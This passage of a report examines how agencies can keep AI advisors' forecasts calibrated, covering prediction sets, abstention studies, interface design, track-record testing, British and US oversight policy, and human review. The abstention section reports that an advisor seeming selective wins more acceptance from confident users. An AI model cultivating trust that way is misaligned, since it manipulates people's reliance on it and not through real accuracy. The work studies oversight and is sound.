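In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), 450 people did one of three labelling tasks with either no list of possible answers from an AI, a list of fixed length, or a list whose length depended on the AI's uncertainty. The fixed and variable lists contained the right answer equally often, but people were more accurate with the variable lists on all three tasks. They were also fastest with variable lists on two tasks, while people without a list were fastest on the third.

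The 90% guarantee is an average, so if one case in ten is a crisis, a system could meet it by succeeding in 95% of routine cases and only 45% of crises. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) adds that there is no single best way for a person to use such a list, and that it is unclear how lists compare with other ways of showing uncertainty.

Lists are also of little use for a yes-or-no question, because they can contain only one answer or both. Ranges work better for quantities, such as how many days a ceasefire will last, but they must be wide enough. In *RehearsalBench* (2026), language models forecast the effects of changes to a simulated company and gave ranges that should have contained the true effect 80% of the time. The leading models' ranges contained it 80% to 100% of the time, but the ranges from two weaker models, Haiku and Gemini Flash, often contained it only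 11% to 50% of the time. An official who relied on those narrower ranges would be overconfident even though the screen showed a range instead of a single number.

### Advisors that decline to answer

An AI advisor that withholds advice when it is likely to be wrong gives its users fewer errors to adopt. But users may draw conclusions from the missing advice. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 US clinicians to treat patients with severe breathing problems, which can have up to three causes at once. Some clinicians saw the AI's prediction for every cause. For others, the system withheld predictions that were likely to mislead and displayed a message that it deferred to the clinician.

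| Predictions likely to mislead | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, although all of them had confirmed that they understood it was not. An intelligence analyst could make the same mistake if an advisor forecast two threats and gave no assessment of a third. The benefits would probably be smaller in practice, because Jabbour and colleagues used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide.

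Declining to give advice can also make an AI advisor more persuasive. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, 455 people made personal finance decisions. Some received advice every time. Others read that the AI would advise only when its input would be beneficial, and then received no advice on two decisions. Among people who considered themselves financially skilled, acceptance of later advice was 53% in the second group and 38% in the first. Among everyone else, it was 68% in the second group and 73% in the first, a difference that could be due to chance.

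The AI withheld advice at random, and its advice was equally sound in both groups. An advisor could therefore win over confident officials by seeming selective, whether or not it was better at recognising its own mistakes. But the people who always received advice were also advised twice to switch to an option that was no better than other good choices, which may have irritated the more confident among them.

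Instructions affect how well a language model chooses when to decline to answer. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, told models that a right answer would earn 1 point, a wrong one would lose 1 point, and "I don't know" would earn 0.4. If p is the chance of being right, answering earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average. This exceeds 0.4 only when p is above 70%, so a model should answer only then. The instructions also asked for a confidence score and included principles such as making no assumptions without evidence.

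On questions about obscure facts, these instructions reduced the share of questions GPT-5 mini answered from 97% to 56%, and the share of those answers that were wrong from 53% to 36%. It declined 64% of the questions it would have got wrong and 19% of those it would have got right, so declining was a sign that its answer was more likely to be wrong. But it still answered too readily. Only about 64% of its answers were right, while a well-calibrated model that followed the payoffs would have been right on more than 70% of the questions it answered. The experiment involved no human users.

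### A ceasefire forecast on two screens

Suppose an AI advisor gives a ceasefire an 82% chance of holding for 90 days, and a government will withdraw its monitors if the chance is at least 80%. The first screen shows only "82%", with no evidence or reasoning for an official to check. If she accepts the number, she will recommend withdrawal.

The second screen asks for her own estimate before showing the AI's, which the system has already completed. She enters 60% and then sees the AI's 82%, with four additions.

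| Addition | What the screen shows | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Her earlier estimate | 60% | Mixed: less overreliance in 2021, but no better scores for physicians |
| A range | Ten runs of the model gave 68% to 89% | Indirect: variable lists improved accuracy in labelling tasks |
| The AI's past record | 28 of 40 similar forecasts came true, at an average forecast of 82% | Moderate: people respond to an AI's accuracy more than to its stated confidence |
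| The strongest contrary evidence | One militia has not signed | Mixed: explanations help when people can check them |

The record is the most useful addition because it shows that similar forecasts came true 70% of the time, which is below the government's threshold. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* cites an experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin in which people's acceptance of an AI's advice depended more on the accuracy they observed than on the AI's stated confidence. Nizri and colleagues note that the accuracy figure Rechkemmer and Yin gave people also influenced trust. But the record covers only 40 forecasts, so the long-run success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 82%.

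The range is easier to misread because it shows how much the model's answer varies between runs, not how often its forecasts are wrong. If all ten runs relied on the same false report, their answers could agree closely and still be badly wrong.

The contrary evidence gives the official something specific to verify. However, the 82% forecast may already account for the militia. If so, an official who lowers it because of the militia would count that evidence twice, so the screen should show whether the forecast includes it.

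None of these experiments combined all four additions. A busy official might read only the largest number on a crowded screen, so that number should be the corrected one. When people in the second city-photograph experiment learned that the AI was overconfident, many rejected its good advice along with the bad. If the agency has enough past forecasts to justify a correction, it can display 70% prominently, with the original 82% and the record underneath, so that the official doesn't have to adjust the forecast herself.

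## Procedures that keep confidence tied to the record

An interface can show an AI advisor's track record only if the agency has kept one. Agencies can also train their analysts, test the advisor and review its claims, whatever the interface looks like. Controlled trials support some of these procedures, while others rest on field experience or expert opinion.

### Scoring three forecasts

To find out whether an AI advisor amplifies or corrects overconfidence, an agency needs three probabilities for each question: the analyst's before she sees the AI's, the AI's before it receives hers, and the final one in the report. Suppose that over a year the analysts' first forecasts have a confidence gap of 8 points, the AI's have a gap of 3, and the final forecasts have a gap of 12. Combining the two has increased overconfidence, perhaps because analysts treat the AI's agreement as independent confirmation.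 An agency that scored only its final reports could not tell that the gap grew when the forecasts were combined.

Comparing forecasts made with and without AI advice on the same questions also reduces the role of chance. If the advice moves 10 of 100 forecasts across the 50% line, only those 10 can change the share that is right, and the standard error of that change (how much it varies by chance) is about 3 percentage points. Using a different set of 100 questions for each group would roughly double the standard error.

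Vague forecasts cannot be scored. Under the Common Analytical Standards that PHIA (2025) sets for UK analysts, judgments should be ones that evidence could prove wrong, each with a hypothesis, a probability phrase and a timeframe. For example, an analyst would write "the two armies are likely to exchange fire before 1 June" rather than "tensions may rise".

The evidence for scoring forecasts comes from field experience. Mandel and Barnes could tell that Canadian analysts were underconfident only because the analysts had written down numbers. But scoring does not necessarily improve judgment. The Good Judgment Project's volunteers received scores regularly and became no better calibrated over the years. Scoring can also lead analysts to choose easy questions, which an agency can prevent by comparing people only on questions they have all answered.

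### How many forecasts it takes

Suppose an agency wants to know whether events its AI advisor calls 90% likely happen 90% of the time or only 75%. It sets a pass mark and counts how many of the forecasts come true.

| Forecasts at 90% with known outcomes | Advisor fails if this many or fewer come true | Chance of failing an advisor that is right 90% of the time | Chance of passing one that is right 75% of the time |
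|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 13% | 23% |
| 40 | 33 | 10% | 10% |
| 70 | 58 | 4% | 4% |

Keeping both risks below 5% takes about 70 forecasts near 90%. If only one in seven of the advisor's forecasts is near 90%, the agency will need about 490 questions. Detecting a smaller error, such as forecasts made at 90% that come true 85% of the time, would take roughly 470 forecasts at 90%.

These figures assume that the outcomes are independent, but one surprise can make every forecast about the same war wrong. If the 70 forecasts cover seven crises, ten for each, and outcomes within a crisis have a correlation of 0.3, they carry only as much information as about 19 independent forecasts (70 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.3)).

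### When crises are too rare

An agency that faces one comparable crisis a year would need 70 years to run this test. After five crises, an advisor that is right 90% of the time has a 59% chance of a perfect record, and one that is right 75% of the time has a 24% chance. The better advisor is therefore only 2.5 times as likely to have a perfect record.

One substitute is to ask about short-term indicators. An agency that asks whether a neighbour will invade within a year can also ask whether the neighbour will call up reservists this month or move field hospitals to the border. PHIA already tells analysts to identify indicators that would change how uncertain they are. A dozen such questions a week would produce more than 600 outcomes a year. Support for this substitute is mostly expert opinion, and the approach fails if skill at forecasting troop movements doesn't extend to forecasting what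 a leader will do with the troops.

Factual tests are faster still. Friedman's surveys collected 30 to 40 judgments from each official, so two surveys would provide about 70. But the officials were more overconfident about forecasts than about present facts, so a factual test may understate how overconfident their forecasts are. Factual tests are also less useful for an AI advisor, which may have memorised the answers. An agency could instead test it on newly written fictional crises that are not in any model's training data, although the outcomes would reflect the writers' assumptions about how crises unfold.

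### How long calibration training lasts

Calibration training has the best experimental support of these procedures. In the Good Judgment Project's randomised trial, the benefit of an hour of training lasted through the forecasting year. But those volunteers forecast often and saw their scores, so an official who takes one course when joining an agency may not benefit for as long.

An agency can measure the effect itself by repeating a factual test every six months, and it can retrain people whose gap between confidence and accuracy has widened. It should also test them before the first course to find out whether they are overconfident or underconfident.

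Judging an AI advisor is a separate skill. *Understanding AI-Enabled Outputs* (2026), a primer for intelligence analysts, argues that most analysts receive little training in what AI outputs represent or how to evaluate them. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered a national security curriculum covering AI's capabilities and limitations. The support for such courses is mainly expert opinion, and even after 20 hours of AI training, the doctors in Pakistan did worse when they were given flawed advice.

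### The CETaS study of British officials

*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed public study of how officials respond to AI-based intelligence. CETaS, the security research centre of Britain's Alan Turing Institute, produced it for the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which assesses intelligence for the government, and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The study drew on interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials, and on an exercise with 16 senior officials from across government.

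The exercise concerned election security. Officials discussed results from a fictional but technically plausible AI system, and scrutinised them much more closely than they would most intelligence. They were all uncomfortable with results that nobody could explain, and wanted other sources to confirm them. They generally trusted AI more to detect an event than to identify its cause. They would use its findings to start an investigation, but not as the sole basis for high-stakes action.

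Participants' technical knowledge varied so much that the experts led the conversation and others were left out of parts of it. One participant felt too ignorant about AI to make a decision.

Hughes and colleagues conclude that AI is valuable because it can find patterns in more data than people can examine. Refusing to use it could therefore breach the UK standard that assessments draw on all relevant information. But AI adds uncertainty, because its results can be wrong when data are incomplete and its reasoning is often opaque. Agencies therefore need to monitor it continuously, and analysts remain responsible for checking its error rates and reflecting its limitations in their judgments. Participants thought that, in most cases, a note in the final report that AI had been used would be enough.

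The study makes six recommendations, each of which could fail in practice.

| Recommendation | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| PHIA writes guidance on describing AI-related uncertainty and when to disclose AI use | Standard caveats become so familiar that readers skip them |
| Reports stay readable for non-experts, with technical detail on request | Nobody asks for the detail |
| The UK's Intelligence Assessment Academy identifies what training analysts need | Analysts learn how AI works but not how often their own system is wrong |
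| Decision-makers and their staff receive basic briefings on AI | A little knowledge makes people too trusting, as Horowitz and Kahn found |
| Experts offer short, optional briefings just before high-stakes meetings | Officials skip them when time is short |
| A formal programme accredits AI systems, and each organisation tests them for its own uses | Officials trust an accredited system on tasks that nobody has tested |

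This is good evidence of what officials say they need before they will trust AI, but it doesn't show whether their caution makes them more accurate. The results in the exercise were invented, so there was no right answer to score their judgments against. Hughes and colleagues also acknowledge that participants may have behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching. The officials knew that the intelligence came from AI, and their scepticism would not protect them from AI claims they don't recognise as AI, such as the false report about the Chinese ship, which looked like ordinary intelligence.

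The study also proposes that analysts combine an AI model's accuracy and its historic consistency into one "statistical confidence" rating, which would inform the probability phrase and confidence statement in the report. Neither measure captures calibration, which is how closely the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. A model that is right 80% of the time every year would score well on consistency and reasonably well on accuracy even if it always displayed 95% confidence. Adding the confidence gap to the rating would reveal the 15-point error.

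Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, said the government would "carefully consider" the findings, according to Government Transformation's *AI pivotal for national security decisions*. PHIA's March 2025 standards do not mention AI, although agencies may have classified guidance on it. NATO's revised AI strategy of July 2024 calls for testing and evaluation arrangements across the alliance.

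### Testing before use and after every update

An advisor that was well calibrated when an agency bought it may not stay that way. Hughes and colleagues cite a study in which machine learning models got worse over time in 91% of cases, as new data diverged from their training data. The study provides field evidence for repeated testing, though it did not measure how quickly a language model's forecasts deteriorate.

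Updating an advisor can make an old correction wrong. Suppose an agency has learned that its advisor is underconfident, so it adjusts the advisor's 75% estimates to 87%. If the next version is well calibrated at 75%, the same correction will make those estimates 12 points overconfident.

The new version's training data may include the outcomes of old questions, so the agency should test both versions on current questions and keep showing analysts the old version's output until enough outcomes are known. This can fail if the supplier replaces models faster than outcomes arrive.

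ODNI's 2025 directive, *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence*, now requires US intelligence agencies to do some of this testing. They must test for unexpected shifts in performance, continuously or at intervals they choose. They must also give at least 30 days' notice of expected changes that could seriously disrupt another agency's work.

The White House memorandum of June 2026 goes further on updates, requiring agencies to ensure that no company can materially change an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies could therefore delay an update until they had tested it. The memorandum also calls for standard testing methods within 120 days, although some may remain classified. But it directs agencies to make the most advanced models available "without delay", so officials who want time to test an update may face pressure to approve it.

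Neither document mentions calibration, so an advisor could pass a test of accuracy and reliability and still be badly overconfident. The directive drew on a 2024 memorandum that the new memorandum replaced, so parts of the directive may have changed.

### Tracing claims to their sources

ODNI's *ICD 206* requires US analysts to cite any source that a judgment, alternative hypothesis or confidence level depends on. Federal News Network reports that in December 2024 ODNI also set rules for citing open sources, including AI services. An example citation from those rules, quoted in Babel Street's *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT with New Standard*, includes the AI platform's name and the prompt.

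Readers can learn from a recorded prompt that AI was involved, but not where any particular claim came from. The same prompt may also produce a different answer the next day. A link to the manifest entry for the Chinese ship would have been more informative than the analyst's question to the chatbot.

The 2025 directive also requires agencies to tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless security prevents it. The requirement does not cover free public chatbots that agencies use unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else. CIA deputy director Michael Ellis has said that analysts are experimenting with ways to evaluate, validate and cite AI-enabled insights, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It*.

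The evidence for source tracing is professional experience and expert opinion. The main weakness of the method is the time it takes. Hughes and colleagues warn that checking AI outputs by hand could use up the time that AI saves. If a report makes 30 claims, three of them wrong, and each takes ten minutes to check, checking them all takes five hours. Checking ten at random takes an hour and 40 minutes and has a 72% chance of finding at least one error, which would justify checking the rest. Reviewers should always check the claims that the main judgment depends on. Citations can also give false reassurance if the AI chose only sources that support its conclusion.

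### Requiring rival hypotheses

Britain created PHIA in response to the Butler Review of 2004, which found that key judgments about Iraq's weapons had not reflected the limits of the intelligence. Under PHIA's standards, analysts should evaluate competing hypotheses systematically and record that they have done so, especially when a judgment is very uncertain or an unlikely outcome would have severe consequences.

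Readers seldom see which alternatives analysts considered or what doubts they had about sources. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, an opinion article, proposes using AI to keep a searchable log of both. A log would help a reviewer reconstruct the reasoning, but a very long one might go unread.

Considering rival hypotheses constrains confidence most directly when their probabilities must add up to 100%. Suppose an analyst considers two explanations for troop movements separately, giving an attack 65% and an exercise 45%. The total is 110%, which exceeds 100% by the same amount Friedman found in his paired questions. Scaling both down proportionally gives 59% and 41%. Friedman's experiment shows the bias exists but did not test this remedy on intelligence reports.

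An AI advisor can also suggest too many rival explanations. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, warns that generative models produce many hypotheses that are convincing but wrong. Suppose an analyst correctly gives an attack a 90% chance, and the AI lists six other explanations. If she gives each of them 5%, the total is 120%, and scaling the numbers down to total 100% cuts the chance of an attack to 75%. She can avoid this by first giving all the alternatives together a 10% chance, then dividing that 10% among them.

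### Review by people who have not seen the AI's answer

The tiebreak procedure that Berger and colleagues studied supports this kind of review, but they tested it only on past answers, which is weaker evidence than a trial inside an agency would be. The reviewer also needs the underlying evidence, because an AI-written summary could repeat the same mistake.

Independence may become harder to maintain as AI takes over more of the work. According to Defense One (2026), Ellis has said that the CIA's planned AI "coworkers" will help draft key judgments and compare drafts with the agency's standards. If the same model does both, it may miss its own errors. The CIA has already used AI to produce a report without human involvement, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). Review may be the first time a person weighs the evidence in such a report.

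Review can turn into routine sign-off, particularly when reviewers are busy. In *Judgment Under tempo*, Edmondson argues from his experience as a US naval intelligence analyst that digital platforms that reward speed can make it harder to keep exercising restraint in judgment.

An agency can sometimes tell from its own records that reviewers are approving claims without checking them properly. Suppose 10% of an advisor's claims are wrong and reviewers reject 0.5% of all its claims. Even if every rejection is correct, they are catching only one error in 20. A higher rejection rate would not prove that review was working, since reviewers might be rejecting sound claims. The agency should therefore also check a random sample of their decisions.

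### Naming who can halt a decision

The US directive requires that intelligence staff be able to challenge and reject an AI's findings, and the White House memorandum keeps commanders and agency heads accountable for the lawful use of AI. Neither specifies who can pause an operation while someone checks a doubtful claim. An agency can name that person in advance for each kind of operation and make sure analysts can reach them.

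*AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (Mackiewicz, 2026) recommends human verification before lethal action, after-action reports on where AI helped or failed, and independent boards to investigate every AI-related failure. These proposals are expert opinion. The Chinese ship case offers some field experience, since officials found the error in time to stop the operation.

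Whether to halt an operation depends on how much harm the delay would do, as well as on the chance of a mistake. Suppose delaying a boarding operation would do a tenth as much harm as boarding the wrong ship, and a check would find any mistake. The officer in charge should then halt whenever she thinks the chance of a mistake is above 10%. If she is 88% sure that the intelligence is right, she should still halt, because that leaves a 12% chance of a mistake.

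Her authority will mean little if she expects blame for every delay. Everyone can see that an operation started late, but any mistake the delay prevented may never become public. Boards that investigate only failures also miss reckless decisions that succeed by luck. To find out whether officers are halting the right operations, an agency would need to review a random sample of both halted and approved operations, including those that went well.
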